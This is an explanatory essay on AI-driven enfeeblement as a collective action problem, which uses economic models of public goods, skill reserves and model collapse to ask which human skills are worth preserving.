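# Enfeeblement as a collective action problem, and why AI aligned to each user may not solve it

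## The argument and the ideas it needs

Enfeeblement is a society's gradual loss of the skill and know-how it needs to run its own affairs, as people come to rely on machines. The literature on long-term risks from artificial intelligence (AI) lists it alongside more sudden dangers, such as new weapons or systems that escape human control. People hand a task to a machine because the machine does it faster or better. They stop practising, the next generation never learns, and eventually too few people can do the work or even check it.

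According to one argument, enfeeblement is a collective action problem, meaning that each person's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. This can happen even if everyone chooses sensibly and no AI malfunctions. Each person gains by delegation, which means letting an AI do a task that the person would otherwise do or learn to do. But the skill that disappears was also useful to other people, and the person delegating doesn't take their loss into account. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, may not solve this problem, because an assistant that serves its own user faithfully would seem to help that user delegate, and everyone else's assistant would do the same.

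### Enfeeblement and its neighbours

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) used "human enfeeblement" broadly, for scenarios in which people grow physically or mentally weaker because of help or interference from AI systems. It recommended that societies keep tracking measures such as numeracy, working memory and attention span to detect any decline. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, tied the word to know-how, which erodes as people delegate more and more important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself and depends on them completely. Know-how is the part that matters for a collective action problem, because one person's missing knowledge may harm strangers much more than that person's weak muscles would.

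Deskilling is an individual's loss of a skill through lack of practice, while never-skilling is the failure to acquire the skill in the first place. A translator who lets her Portuguese lapse has deskilled, but her country has lost little as long as enough other people speak it. A craft can also die out without any craftsman getting worse at it, if the last generation retires and no apprentices replace them.

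Job loss may cause enfeeblement. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's account, AI does more and more work faster and more cheaply, and the people it displaces struggle to get back into their industries and then have little incentive to learn anything. But workers can also lose their skills while still employed, if they spend all day approving a machine's output, and people who lose their jobs can keep their skills. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI risks, has separate entries for mass unemployment, concentration of power and enfeeblement.

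Loss of power is harder to separate from enfeeblement. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and taxonomy, classifies people "becoming cognitively enfeebled" under loss of human agency and autonomy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a humanity that has handed over its functions out of convenience and is neither flourishing nor in effective control. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) treats gradual de-skilling as part of a slow decline in human autonomy, a claim that is part of the wider debate over gradual disempowerment.

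Still, a society can lose either skill or power and keep the other. A coup can strip a highly skilled population of power overnight. A population that has forgotten how its electricity grid works may still vote on who runs it, though it will have trouble judging the candidates. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and of any realistic means of restoring it. They add that this could happen amid material prosperity. On their account, delegation alone is not enough to cause it, because people may keep the right to decide, other options to switch to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

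### Russell's cruise ship

The argument goes back to a few pages near the end of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and most of his book is about how to keep control of machines more capable than people. He proposes a design for machines that would remain beneficial, then raises enfeeblement as something that could go wrong even if the design worked.

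Russell estimates that the more than a hundred billion people who have lived have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching so that civilisation could continue. Until now it had no other way to continue, because written knowledge had no effect until somebody learned it. Machines can both store knowledge and act on it without a human reader. He thinks that once people have no practical need to pass their civilisation on, the process will be very hard to reverse. "We would become passengers in a cruise ship run by machines", he writes, on a cruise that never ends, as in the animated film *WALL-E*. He also retells E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), whose characters depend on an all-providing Machine that they understand less and less. When it deteriorates, they know only ritual formulas for repairing it.

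Russell anticipates the reply that well-designed machines would never allow this. He grants that they might refuse to take over because they respect the human wish to stay competent, but he doubts that people would go along. He writes, "There is a tragedy of the commons at work here." For any one person, it may seem pointless to spend years of hard study on what machines already know, but if everyone reasons that way, the human race loses its autonomy. Russell gives the commons argument only one sentence in the book, without a model or an account of who loses what when a particular person stops learning.

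The passage also combines two diagnoses. Russell calls people "myopic" and "lazy", which suggests that they misjudge their own long-term good. But in a tragedy of the commons, everyone may be right about their own interests and the result can still be bad for all. The difference matters a great deal for alignment, because an assistant devoted to its user's long-term interests could in principle correct short-sightedness, say by making the user practise, but would have no such reason to prevent a loss that falls on strangers. When Russell (2022) returned to the subject in *If We Succeed*, he leaned towards short-sightedness as the explanation. He imagined humanity as "a race of lotus eaters, progressively enfeebled". The machines might volunteer to stand back, but people find exertion tiring and may build machines that are a little too helpful.

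In 2019, Russell wrote that the solution to enfeeblement "seems to be cultural, not technical." He wants a movement that turns people's ideals towards autonomy and ability and away from dependency. He likens it to a modern version of Sparta's military ethos and concedes that it would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) paraphrases him more softly, as asking for a response that is cultural and not just technical. There is some basis for this, because Russell also says that superintelligent machines might have to help shape the solution.

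Russell himself gave a reason to worry about the cultural remedy. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he said that much of existing culture rewards learning, from school grades to Nobel prizes, mostly because societies needed competent people. Once that need goes, he said, the rewards may decay very rapidly unless people take steps to prevent it. A cultural remedy would therefore have to preserve these rewards after machines have removed the main reason for them.

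Rousse objects that Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. Rousse thinks the deeper loss is the capacity to care, and breaks it down into skills that people can cultivate: openness to what matters, the ability to put a concern into words, commitment without guarantees, and the coordination of promises and requests with others. Someone who lets an AI draft all her messages and positions gets less practice at working out what she is committed to. If Rousse is right, more skills might fade than Russell's discussion of knowledge suggests. The structure of the argument stays the same, and it may apply even more strongly to a skill like keeping promises, which largely benefits other people.

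### Individually rational choices

Grey and Segerie restate the worry without the idea of a commons. In their survey, they describe enfeeblement as "the accumulation of individually rational choices", countless small decisions to let AI navigate, remember facts or solve problems. Each choice makes it slightly harder to act without AI, which makes the next one more attractive. At some point, going back may become practically impossible, even if everyone can see the danger. Competition also pushes organisations to automate decisions on hiring, lending or diagnosis, and individuals then lose the human officials who used to exercise judgement on their behalf.

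This is closer to economics than Russell's version, but it leaves out a step. If delegating today makes it harder for the same person to act independently tomorrow, the harm falls on the person who decides, and a far-sighted person would take it into account. Such a spiral is a problem of habit or foresight, and someone alone on an island with an AI could fall into it. It becomes a collective action problem only if the delegation also makes things worse for somebody else. Grey and Segerie discuss collective action problems under a separate heading, as one of several conditions that amplify other risks. Connecting enfeeblement to collective action requires some vocabulary from economics.

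### Four ideas from economics

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the person who decides to take it. Someone who keeps bees for honey also improves the apple crop next door, but has no reason to consider that benefit when deciding how many hives to keep.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. A street lamp gives the second pedestrian as much light as the first, and it also lights the street for people who don't pay their taxes.

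Free riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. For example, someone who listens to a donation-funded radio station every morning but never donates is a free rider.

These combine in a collective action problem. Suppose a lane floods because its ditch is blocked. The residents would all rather spend a Saturday clearing the ditch than live with the flooding, but each would prefer to stay home while the others do the work, so the ditch stays blocked. In the classic treatment of the problem, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a shared interest does not by itself produce joint action, especially in a large group, where one member's contribution makes no visible difference.

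Russell's phrase "the tragedy of the commons" comes from a 1968 article by Garrett Hardin. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) summarises Hardin as arguing that everyone who shares a resource will take as much from it as possible until it collapses. The paper calls this "at best an oversimplification", because Elinor Ostrom (1990) found lasting commons that had controls on who could enter and rules among their members. So the tragedy is a claim about incentives where no such rules exist.

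The metaphor is also slightly off. Shared competence, the stock of skill and knowledge in a population that benefits people other than those who hold it, doesn't generally wear out through use, as grass does when cows eat it. It shrinks when too few people renew it, which makes it look more like the ditch than the pasture. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, keeps the metaphor but applies it to the mechanism that regenerates expertise in the professions, which Lovett argues firms overuse. In this account, a firm that abolishes a beginner's post keeps the whole saving, while the loss of a future expert is spread over every organisation that depends on the profession. Lovett presents the depletion of whole professions as a prediction from theory and says that nobody has observed it yet.

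### The argument in six premises

"Individually aligned AI" means AI that faithfully serves its own user's goals, whatever the effects on others.

1. Delegating a task to AI is often the best choice for the person who delegates it.
2. Delegation lowers skill, through deskilling or never-skilling.
3. Part of the benefit of a skill falls on people other than the one who holds it.
4. So, when people decide separately, shared competence falls below the level that they would choose jointly.
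5. Individually aligned AI acts on the interests of each user separately, and so leaves this gap in place.
6. So closing the gap takes some coordination beyond individual alignment.

An example with invented numbers shows how the first four fit together. Suppose that learning a skill takes each person 10 units of effort and gives the learner a benefit of 12, plus another 5 spread over everyone else. An AI then offers 6 units of the learner's benefit for no effort. If everybody learns anyway, each person ends up with 7 (12 from their own skill plus 5 from other people's, minus 10 for effort). If everybody delegates to the AI, each ends up with 6. But each person does better by delegating whatever the others do, getting 11 instead of 7 if the others learn and 6 instead of 2 if the others delegate. So everybody delegates, even though they would all prefer that everybody learned.

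If the benefit to others is 3 instead of 5, the problem disappears. Universal learning then yields 5 and universal delegation still yields 6, so people are better off giving up the skill. The problem arises only when the benefit to others exceeds the 4 units that each person saves by delegating. Even a large loss of skill therefore does not prove that anything has gone wrong.

Premises 1, 2 and 3 are empirical, and may hold for some skills but not others. Premise 4 is conceptual. It follows from the first three if the benefit to others is large enough and nothing else, such as wages or licensing rules, already makes up the difference. Whether those conditions hold is also an empirical question. Premise 5 mostly spells out the definition of individual alignment, but it also depends on what users in fact want. If a user cares about the neighbours' competence, the assistant would have to take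 that into account. Premise 6 is inferred from premises 4 and 5. "Coordination" here can mean anything from a social norm or a tax to assistants that bargain with one another, and the inference doesn't establish whether any of these would work or whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

Premise 3 depends on an assumption about AI as well as one about people. Lovett assumes that AI will keep needing human oversight wherever the stakes are high. If AI became reliable enough to need none, skilled people would no longer protect others by catching its mistakes. The argument would then have to rest on other things competent people do for one another, above all on their capacity for self-government, which Hendrycks and Mazeika fear could be lost.

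## Which human skills are public goods, and what they are worth

Premise 3 of the argument requires that a skill greatly benefit other people, and that nobody already pays the skilled person for that benefit. Almost any skill benefits others a little, but skills differ a great deal in how large the benefit is and how much of it is already paid for.

Strictly speaking, a skill is never a public good, but the results of using it can be, such as a published proof or a shorter blackout. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, a paper on the causes of economic growth, Romer (1990) compared the design for a new product with the ability to add. Any number of people can use the same design at once, but the ability to add is tied to one human body, which can't be in two places or work on many problems at a time. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and when people die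 their skills are lost. Romer concluded that markets can supply such abilities in the usual way, since people can refuse to use a skill until somebody pays.

### Who gets the benefit

The private benefit of a skill is what its holder gains from it, such as finding her own way home or earning a wage. A skill can help other people without having much external benefit if they pay for the help. A plumber, for example, considers her future fees when she decides to learn plumbing, so she has already taken her customers' benefit into account, at least roughly.

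Other benefits stay within a firm or a profession. One employee who understands the old payroll system saves the whole office trouble, and her employer can pay her to stay. In a profession, all employers draw on Lovett's shared pool of experts, even if they never trained anybody. But an auditor whom one bank hires isn't available to the next bank, so the pool is not a public good in the economist's sense. It still raises the question of who trains beginners, which a profession can at least try to settle among its members through dues or licensing rules.

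Skilled people benefit the wider public in several ways. They catch errors in things that others rely on, such as a wrong dose in a reference table or a faulty answer from an AI. They teach, and some of their pupils teach others. They publish solutions, so others with the same problem don't have to start from nothing. Some are also ready to step in when a system fails, which protects people who have never heard of them.

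AI can take over some of this work more easily than the rest. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), a critical essay that shares its main title with Lovett's paper, cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Its predictions are lasting additions to public knowledge. If a published solution is correct, it matters little to readers whether a person or a machine found it. Standing ready is harder for AI to take over, because the need arises when the machine has stopped working.

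### Four skills

Mental arithmetic is almost entirely a private good. Someone who can estimate a bill in her head is harder to overcharge. The public benefits a little when a journalist notices that a budget figure is a thousand times too large, but a few such journalists are enough, and they can use a calculator. Kallel and El Louadi observe that calculators did not eliminate mathematicians but raised the level of work people expected from them.

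The benefits of map reading are also mostly private, until satellite navigation fails. RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* put the cost of a long GPS outage at $1 billion a day. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*, a summary of the same research, a 30-day outage during the planting season could cost as much as $45 billion, although outages up to then had lasted less than a day. A paper map would not help a farmer whose tractor steers by satellite, so the public value of map reading is only the part of these losses that human navigators could prevent by getting ambulances and ships where they need to go. These navigators' employers can require them to stay in practice.

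Most of the enormous benefits of surgery go to patients who pay for them, directly or through taxes and insurance. The public benefits come from training younger surgeons, publishing techniques and reporting devices that don't work. A separate problem is that patients can't tell whether a surgeon who has worked with AI for years could still finish an operation without it. Bauer (2026) studied the general form of this problem in *Insuring the Fallback*. When an AI can write as well as an expert, a fluent report no longer proves that the people who signed it know the subject. Clients may then pay too little for preserved skill, even though they would benefit from it. This market failure is easy to confuse with an externality, but it arises from missing information and involves no harm to strangers.

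Grid operation fits premise 3 best. On December 23, 2015, hackers cut off power to nearly 250,000 homes and businesses in western Ukraine and wrecked some of the digital controls that operators needed to restore it remotely. E&E News reported that the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era. Crews drove out, found the breakers and restored the power by hand within six hours. The manual controls helped, but they would have been little use to people who didn't know where to find them. The crews couldn't have restored power only to customers who had paid for their training, and reconnecting one house on a line left no less power for the house next door.

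The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 also required skilled restoration, though the cause was not an attack. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, summarises the expert panel's final report, which attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Operators used "black starts", starting power plants without any outside supply and then connecting the small working areas to one another. Some of the first attempts failed and certain lines kept tripping, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission system was fully back shortly after midnight and Spain's by four in the morning. It is hard to say how much longer less practised operators would have taken, but nobody can write the whole repair procedure in advance when many causes interact.

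Even in this case, someone may already be paying. A power company bills nearly everyone who would benefit from its repair crews, and a regulator can order it to keep the crews and let it charge customers for the cost. That makes the crews easier to fund than a public good that depends on volunteers. But a blackout still harms customers more than it harms the company, which loses some sales while they lose stock, a day's work and occasionally their lives.

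### Why a grazed commons is the looser model

Shared competence shrinks when too few people renew it, not when people use it, so it also needs a different remedy from an overgrazed pasture. In *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, Romer (1990) pointed out that property rights can solve the pasture's problem because an owner has a reason to limit the herd. Limiting the use of knowledge would only waste it. If too few people keep a skill alive, the remedy is to get more people to learn it, and someone has to provide the time and money.

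In Kallel and El Louadi's model of general knowledge, next year's stock equals this year's stock, minus a fixed share that depreciates, plus whatever people newly contribute. The same rule works for the number of experts. Suppose a country has 1,000 experts and 4% retire each year, so 40 recruits a year keep the number steady. If recruitment drops to 20 a year, the number falls slowly towards 500, with about 830 still working after ten years. This decline happens without anyone overusing anything, and for a long time people will not notice much of a shortage.

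The pasture comparison still applies when many regions need the same emergency engineers at once. A reserve of engineers protects every region as long as the regions don't all need it on the same day. But if one faulty update brings down fifty systems that run on the same AI, fifty operators call the same engineers, and a crew sent to one is unavailable to the others. A reserve large enough for separate accidents may then be much too small.

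### How many people have to keep a skill

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that public goods differ in how individual contributions add up. Hal Varian, another economist, applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which illustrates it with a city's defences. If the strength of the city wall depends on the total work everyone puts in, the city's safety depends on the sum of contributions. If attackers will come over at the lowest point, it depends on the weakest contribution. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best contribution, which economists call the "best shot".

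Suppose that *n* identical people each gain *v* if a system works, that a person loses *c* for each unit of effort they contribute, and that the chance *P* of the system working rises with total effort *X*, but at a decreasing rate. If people choose separately, they stop adding effort when another unit would bring the person contributing it no more than they lose, at *vP′(X) = c*. If they chose jointly, they would continue until *nvP′(X) = c*, because each unit benefits all *n* of them. So as the group grows, total effort stays the same when people choose separately, but would rise if they chose jointly.

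Suppose the chance of failure is *e*^(−*X*) and *v* is ten times *c*. People acting separately would then accept a 10% chance of failure, however many there are. A hundred people deciding together would reduce it to 0.1%.

If the weakest contribution decides the outcome, the gap between what people choose separately and what they would choose jointly can disappear. One person's extra effort achieves nothing unless everyone matches it, so each improvement would require the same extra effort from all hundred people. Jointly, they would still choose a 10% chance of failure, which is also the best result they can sustain separately. But if everybody expects the others to neglect their part, nobody has a reason to do any better, and the result may be no effort at all. Varian also shows that when some people find the effort much harder than others do, the most reluctant person sets the level for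 everybody, which makes large groups less reliable.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions in a laboratory. Participants free rode least when the smallest contribution set the level of the public good, and most when the largest did.

Publishing solutions is close to the best-shot case. One good method for repairing a heart valve is enough for the world, and the danger is that everyone waits for someone else to develop it. Catching errors is closer to a sum, since a second checker finds some mistakes the first missed, though a twentieth finds hardly any. In an operating theatre or a control room, the weakest contribution can decide the outcome. One person with unwashed hands, for example, can undo everyone else's care during an operation. It is hard to think of a technical skill that works this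 way across a whole society, so for most skills the public does not need everyone to be competent.

Even for a best-shot good, where only the most skilled contribution counts, society needs more than one competent person. Experts fall ill, retire and die, and some have to spend time teaching. They also have to be near the problem. A US official told E&E News that manual control is easier to maintain for a utility that covers one small region than for one spread over several states. Political judgement may be the main skill for which a few competent people are not enough. Voters can let engineers run a power grid, but they stop governing themselves if they also let someone else decide which engineers to trust.

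### Leaving it to specialists

A defender of specialisation can argue that a fall from millions of competent people to thousands is no cause for alarm. Almost nobody can perform surgery, and hardly anyone thinks that this enfeebles society. People live well because each of them learns a few things and relies on strangers for everything else. If a skill takes 1,000 hours to learn, teaching it to 10 million people takes 10 billion hours, most of them wasted if 5,000 practitioners are enough. Varian's analysis points the same way, since in both the sum and the best-shot case it is efficient for those who can contribute at the lowest cost to do the work. When AI makes a skill rare, the people who still have it can charge more, and higher pay attracts learners. On this view, the number of experts settles near the number that society needs.

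Employers also have their own reasons to keep workers in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers when it functions but sometimes fails. Giving workers more of the task lowers output now but builds skill the firm may need later. The firm chooses to do some of this even when its workers have no other job to go to. When they can leave and firms can't compete on pay, a job that builds skill also attracts good applicants. Clients could strengthen the incentive. In Bauer's model, a provider that has kept its human skill expects to pay damages less often, so it can afford to promise compensation that an unskilled rival could not. Clients can therefore take the promise as a sign of competence.

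This objection defeats any version of the argument that treats every decline in the number of skilled people as a loss. But it depends on pay reflecting the benefit to others, and sometimes pay doesn't. *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2015) collects estimates of how much various professions benefit people who don't pay them. One estimate of medical research's benefit to others is more than 15% of GDP. Another suggests that the financial profession's income includes 1.4% of GDP that it obtains by capturing wealth rather than creating it. Lockwood said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that primary school teachers and medical researchers had by far the largest uncompensated benefits of any profession they found. The paper calls these estimates highly uncertain, and they don't concern AI. Still, teachers and researchers are trained specialists,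 and competition for their services has not raised their pay to match their benefit to others.

The trouble with keeping people ready in case of a failure is mostly timing. In what Lovett calls the Human Reserve Paradox, organisations need expertise in reserve, but each would bear the cost of its own reserve while the benefits spread to all. On an ordinary day, the reserve is worth little to any buyer. In a crisis, buyers will pay almost any price for a competent engineer, but it is too late to train one. An investor could in theory train engineers now and hope to charge very high prices later, but would have to wait, perhaps for decades, and then persuade a government to let those prices stand during a blackout.

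Limited liability widens the gap. A company with $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, even if its failure costs the public $10 billion, so it has little reason to prepare for the other $9.5 billion. Bauer finds that insurance extends the range of jobs over which a promise of compensation separates skilled providers from unskilled ones only if the insurer inspects the provider. The range depends on the provider's own capital plus the share of the insurer's capacity that comes with real inspection. Suppose a provider has $1 million of its own and its insurer can cover $10 million. If the insurer never checks whether staff have stayed in practice, the relevant total is $1 million. If its audits uncover the truth half the time, the total rises to $6 million, leaving aside the insurer's mark-up. Even then, the compensation goes to clients, and people who have no contract with the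 provider remain unprotected.

### Skills that ought to lapse

A blunter objection is that a skill isn't worth keeping once a machine does the work better. History offers plenty of support for this view. Kallel and El Louadi go back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and note that printing and the internet caused similar alarm. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, an essay on what happens when people stop cultivating expertise, concedes that relying on things nobody understands can be worthwhile. Aspirin relieved pain for most of a century before anyone could explain how. Time spent maintaining an old skill could also go towards learning a new one. After the attack in Ukraine, the security specialist Cris Thomas told E&E News that pursuing manual control of the American grid at the expense of better cyberdefence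 would be "a step backward". FCW (2016), a magazine on government technology, reported a warning that the change might be costly and that automation had made the necessary skills less common.

The objection is right about skills that matter only when people use them every day. For skills held in reserve, "better" is ambiguous. Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI's capability (the quality of its output when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). An AI's output can improve enormously while the AI fails as often as before, so people need the fallback just as often. Whether a reserve of human skill is worth having depends on how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do, how much of that harm skilled people could prevent, and what it takes to keep them in practice.

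Suppose that 10 million people depend on a system with a 1% chance of failing badly in any year, and that a failure would cost them $10 billion in total. A reserve of 1,000 people who can run the system by hand would cut that loss by 60%, or $6 billion, which saves an average of $60 million a year. Keeping the reserve trained would cost $20,000 per member each year, or $20 million in total, leaving a net gain of $40 million a year.

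Yet each beneficiary gains only $6 a year. An equal share of the cost would be $2, so everyone should be willing to pay it, but nobody can buy the reserve alone. If all members of the reserve contribute equally to its benefits, one person who spends $20,000 on staying in practice produces $60,000 in benefits, of which she receives a little over half a cent. She may volunteer out of public spirit, but her own benefit is too small to justify the expense.

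If the annual chance of failure is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same reserve is worth $6 million a year but still costs $20 million. It should then be disbanded, even if its members' skill is admirable. The reserve breaks even at one failure every 300 years.

People can't easily learn from experience whether the risk is high enough to justify the reserve. A system with a 1% yearly risk of disaster has about a 60% chance of running for fifty years without one, and a system with a 0.1% risk has about a 95% chance. So fifty years without a disaster are only weak evidence that the reserve is a waste of money. The loss from a failure can also grow as the risk falls. If AI makes failures ten times rarer but people come to depend on the system for ten times as much, the reserve is worth the same as before.

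The comparison should include machines as well as people. RTI International found that a long GPS outage would cost far more than building backup systems, which supports building those systems but not necessarily keeping navigators. In the example, if spare equipment had already cut the loss from $10 billion to $3 billion, a reserve that prevented 60% of the remaining loss would save $18 million a year at the 1% risk, slightly less than it costs.

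Keeping a skill too long is easier to correct than dropping it too soon. The paper *AI Debris* (2026) argues that removing a failed AI system does not bring back the human capacity it displaced, because organisations are likely to be short of skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in their own judgement. Keeping the reserve when the risk is really 0.1% wastes $14 million a year, and the society can stop at any time. Dropping it when the risk is really 1% forgoes $40 million a year until someone has rebuilt it, which might take a decade if the last instructors have retired. When the risk is unclear, this is a reason to let a skill go slowly and to keep enough teachers to bring it back, but not to keep every skill for ever.

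By this reckoning, premise 3 mostly fails for mental arithmetic and holds for map reading only in a few jobs. In surgery, it holds for what surgeons teach, publish and report, but not for most of what they do for their own patients. Restarting a power grid without its usual computers is the clearest case where it holds, provided bad failures are not too rare and regulators haven't already made the companies pay for the crews. Many of the skills people hand over to AI will be more like arithmetic than restarting a grid, and losing them may be sad without being a collective action problem.

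## Why delegating can be each person's best choice

Even if a skill greatly benefits strangers, its loss is a collective action problem only if the people who drop it are acting in their own interest. Premise 1 is that they are. This needs explaining, because people kept many useful skills alive for centuries without anyone organising them. If self-interest was enough to preserve these skills before AI, it isn't obvious why it should stop being enough.

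### A thousand people and one skill

Suppose each of 1,000 people can keep up a skill, such as spotting mistakes in official figures, with 10 units of effort. AI gives everyone a benefit of 8, whether or not they keep the skill. Each person who keeps it gains another 4 and also adds 0.02 to the benefit of each of the 1,000 people, including themselves.

If everyone keeps the skill, each gets 22: 8 from AI, 4 from their own skill and 20 from everyone's skill combined, minus 10 for effort. Someone who drops it while the other 999 keep it gets about 28, because she still gets nearly all of the 20 and avoids the effort. If everyone drops it, each gets only 8.

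Each person does better by dropping the skill, whatever the others do, because keeping it means giving up 10 to get back only 4.02. Someone who drops it gains about 6 and leaves the others about 20 worse off in total, but each of them loses only 0.02, which is too little to notice or complain about.

Before AI, the skill was worth 12 to its holder, who had no other way of getting the 8 units that AI now provides. Keeping it cost 10 and brought in 12.02, so people kept it out of self-interest, without any subsidy or agreement, and each got 22. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes learning before AI as "a public good produced as a by-product of private effort". AI gave each person 8 units for free without taking anything away, and as a result they all ended up with 8 instead of 22.

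A slightly better AI would not fix this. Suppose AI gives everyone *g* instead of 8, and makes the skill worth *g* less to its holder. Once *g* exceeds 2.02, the skill is no longer worth the effort for any one person, so everyone drops it and gets *g*. They are then worse off than before AI unless *g* is more than 22. The damage is greatest when AI is only just good enough to make people drop the skill. At *g* = 3, for example, everyone falls from 22 to 3. All this assumes AI doesn't catch the mistakes in official figures. If it caught most of them, the skill's shared benefit might fall from 20 to below 6, and with *g* at 8 people would be right to drop it.

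The game fits the economist Thomas Schelling's extension of the prisoner's dilemma to many people, in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). In the two-person dilemma, each person does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. In Schelling's version, many people face the same choice between two actions. One action is better for each person whatever the rest do, but everyone benefits when others choose the other action. Schelling also asked how many people would have to cooperate to be better off than if nobody did, even with everyone else free riding. Here it takes 301 people keeping the skill. Each of them then gets 8.02, just above the 8 they would get if everyone dropped it, while the 699 free riders each get 14.02. Joining a group of 301 would be better than having no group, but any member would do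 better still by leaving, so the group needs something to bind its members, such as a contract.

The example also assumes that the thousandth skilled person helps others as much as the first, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that 100 skilled people can provide the whole shared benefit of 20, each adding 0.2 for everyone. Specialisation is then by far the best arrangement, because the 900 people who drop the skill get 28 each and the 100 who keep it get 22 each. But each potential specialist would still lose 10 and gain only 4.2 by keeping the skill, and so has reason to drop it.

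People who deal with one another repeatedly often escape such dilemmas. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, cites Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move did well, and Ostrom's finding that communication favours people who return cooperation. Hila argues that delegation turns into a prisoner's dilemma, and degrades shared standards of knowledge, when communication and institutional norms don't restrain it. Reciprocity would be difficult among 1,000 people, though. They would have to find out who had let the skill lapse, and they could retaliate within the game only by letting their own skill lapse too, which would hurt people who had kept the skill as much as those who hadn't.

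### When AI gets worse as more people use it

In the 1,000-person game, AI works equally well however many people use it. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) studies what might happen if AI got worse as more people used it. "Model collapse" is the loss of accuracy and variety in AI models trained on the output of earlier models. As more people delegate their writing to AI, more of the next model's training material comes from AI, which may make that model worse.

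In the game, pairs of people work on a joint product, such as a report. Each person can do their share of the work, do nothing, or have AI do it. Human work subtracts *c*<sub>h</sub> from the worker's own payoff for the effort and adds *b*/2 to both partners' payoffs. Using AI subtracts a smaller amount, *c*<sub>a</sub>, and adds *a*/2 to both. Doing nothing changes neither payoff. AI work starts out as good as human work, but its quality falls linearly as its use spreads, so *a* = *b* − *mx*, where *x* is the share of the population using AI and *m* is the strength of model collapse. People copy others who have higher payoffs, and the population eventually settles into a stable pattern. Social welfare is the average payoff.

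Without AI, people work only if their own half of the benefit exceeds the cost, that is, if *b* is more than 2*c*<sub>h</sub>. Baumann and colleagues call such tasks "high-incentive". On "low-incentive" tasks, nobody works, even if both partners would gain from working together. Making AI available affects four types of task differently. The table gives their results for a human cost of 2, an AI cost of 1.5, a benefit *b* of 4.5 for high-incentive tasks and 3.5 for low-incentive ones, and *m* equal to 0.4 for weak collapse and 2 for strong.

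| Incentive and collapse | Example | Without AI | With AI | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, weak | Automated transcription | Nobody works | Everyone uses AI | Rises from 0 to 1.6 |
| Low, strong | Documenting public code | Nobody works | A quarter use AI, the rest do nothing | Rises from 0 to 0.375 |
| High, weak | AI-assisted diagnosis | Everyone works | Everyone uses AI | Rises from 2.5 to 2.6 |
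| High, strong | Journalism, poetry | Everyone works | Half use AI, half work | Falls from 2.5 to 2.25 |

The last row illustrates the paper's main result, Theorem 1. If a task is high-incentive and the population settles into a stable mixture of human and AI work, the average payoff is always lower than it was without AI.

This happens because each AI user passes half of the loss in quality on to a partner. With these numbers, someone who switches to AI saves 0.5 in effort, so she keeps using it as long as her own half of the drop in quality is less than 0.5. The mixture is stable when her half is exactly 0.5, because she then does equally well with or without AI. At that point the whole drop is 1, so each AI user saves 0.5 in effort but causes a total loss of 1 in quality. With half the population using AI, the average person is 0.25 worse off. The theorem doesn't depend on these numbers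 or on quality falling linearly.

A little AI use would help these people, but they use too much. If they chose jointly, an eighth of them would use AI and the average payoff would be 2.53, slightly better than without it. People overuse AI even under weak collapse, where it makes everyone better off. The average payoff would be 2.66 if 62.5% used it, compared with 2.6 when everyone does. The early stages could also mislead people about where they are heading, because under strong collapse the average payoff rises at first. It returns to its old level of 2.5 when a quarter of the population uses AI, and then keeps falling even though each person who switches to it still gains.

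Theorem 1 doesn't cover every loss. If *m* is 0.9, the collapse still counts as weak, everyone uses AI, and the average drops to 2.1. The average is higher under strong collapse with *m* at 2, because the AI deteriorates so quickly that half the population won't use it.

Habits can make AI more harmful. Baumann and colleagues also consider people who divide their time between "busy-work", a low-incentive task that AI improves, and "poetry", a high-incentive task that AI makes worse. In the extreme case, each person has to treat both tasks the same way. With the parameters they chose for this version, AI lowers the average payoff by 0.12 when people do only poetry. The loss is 0.75 when they spend 56% of their time on busy-work, because they carry a habit that benefits them in busy-work into all of their poetry. If busy-work takes up more than 62.5% of their time, AI makes people better off,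 but only because they would stop working altogether without it.

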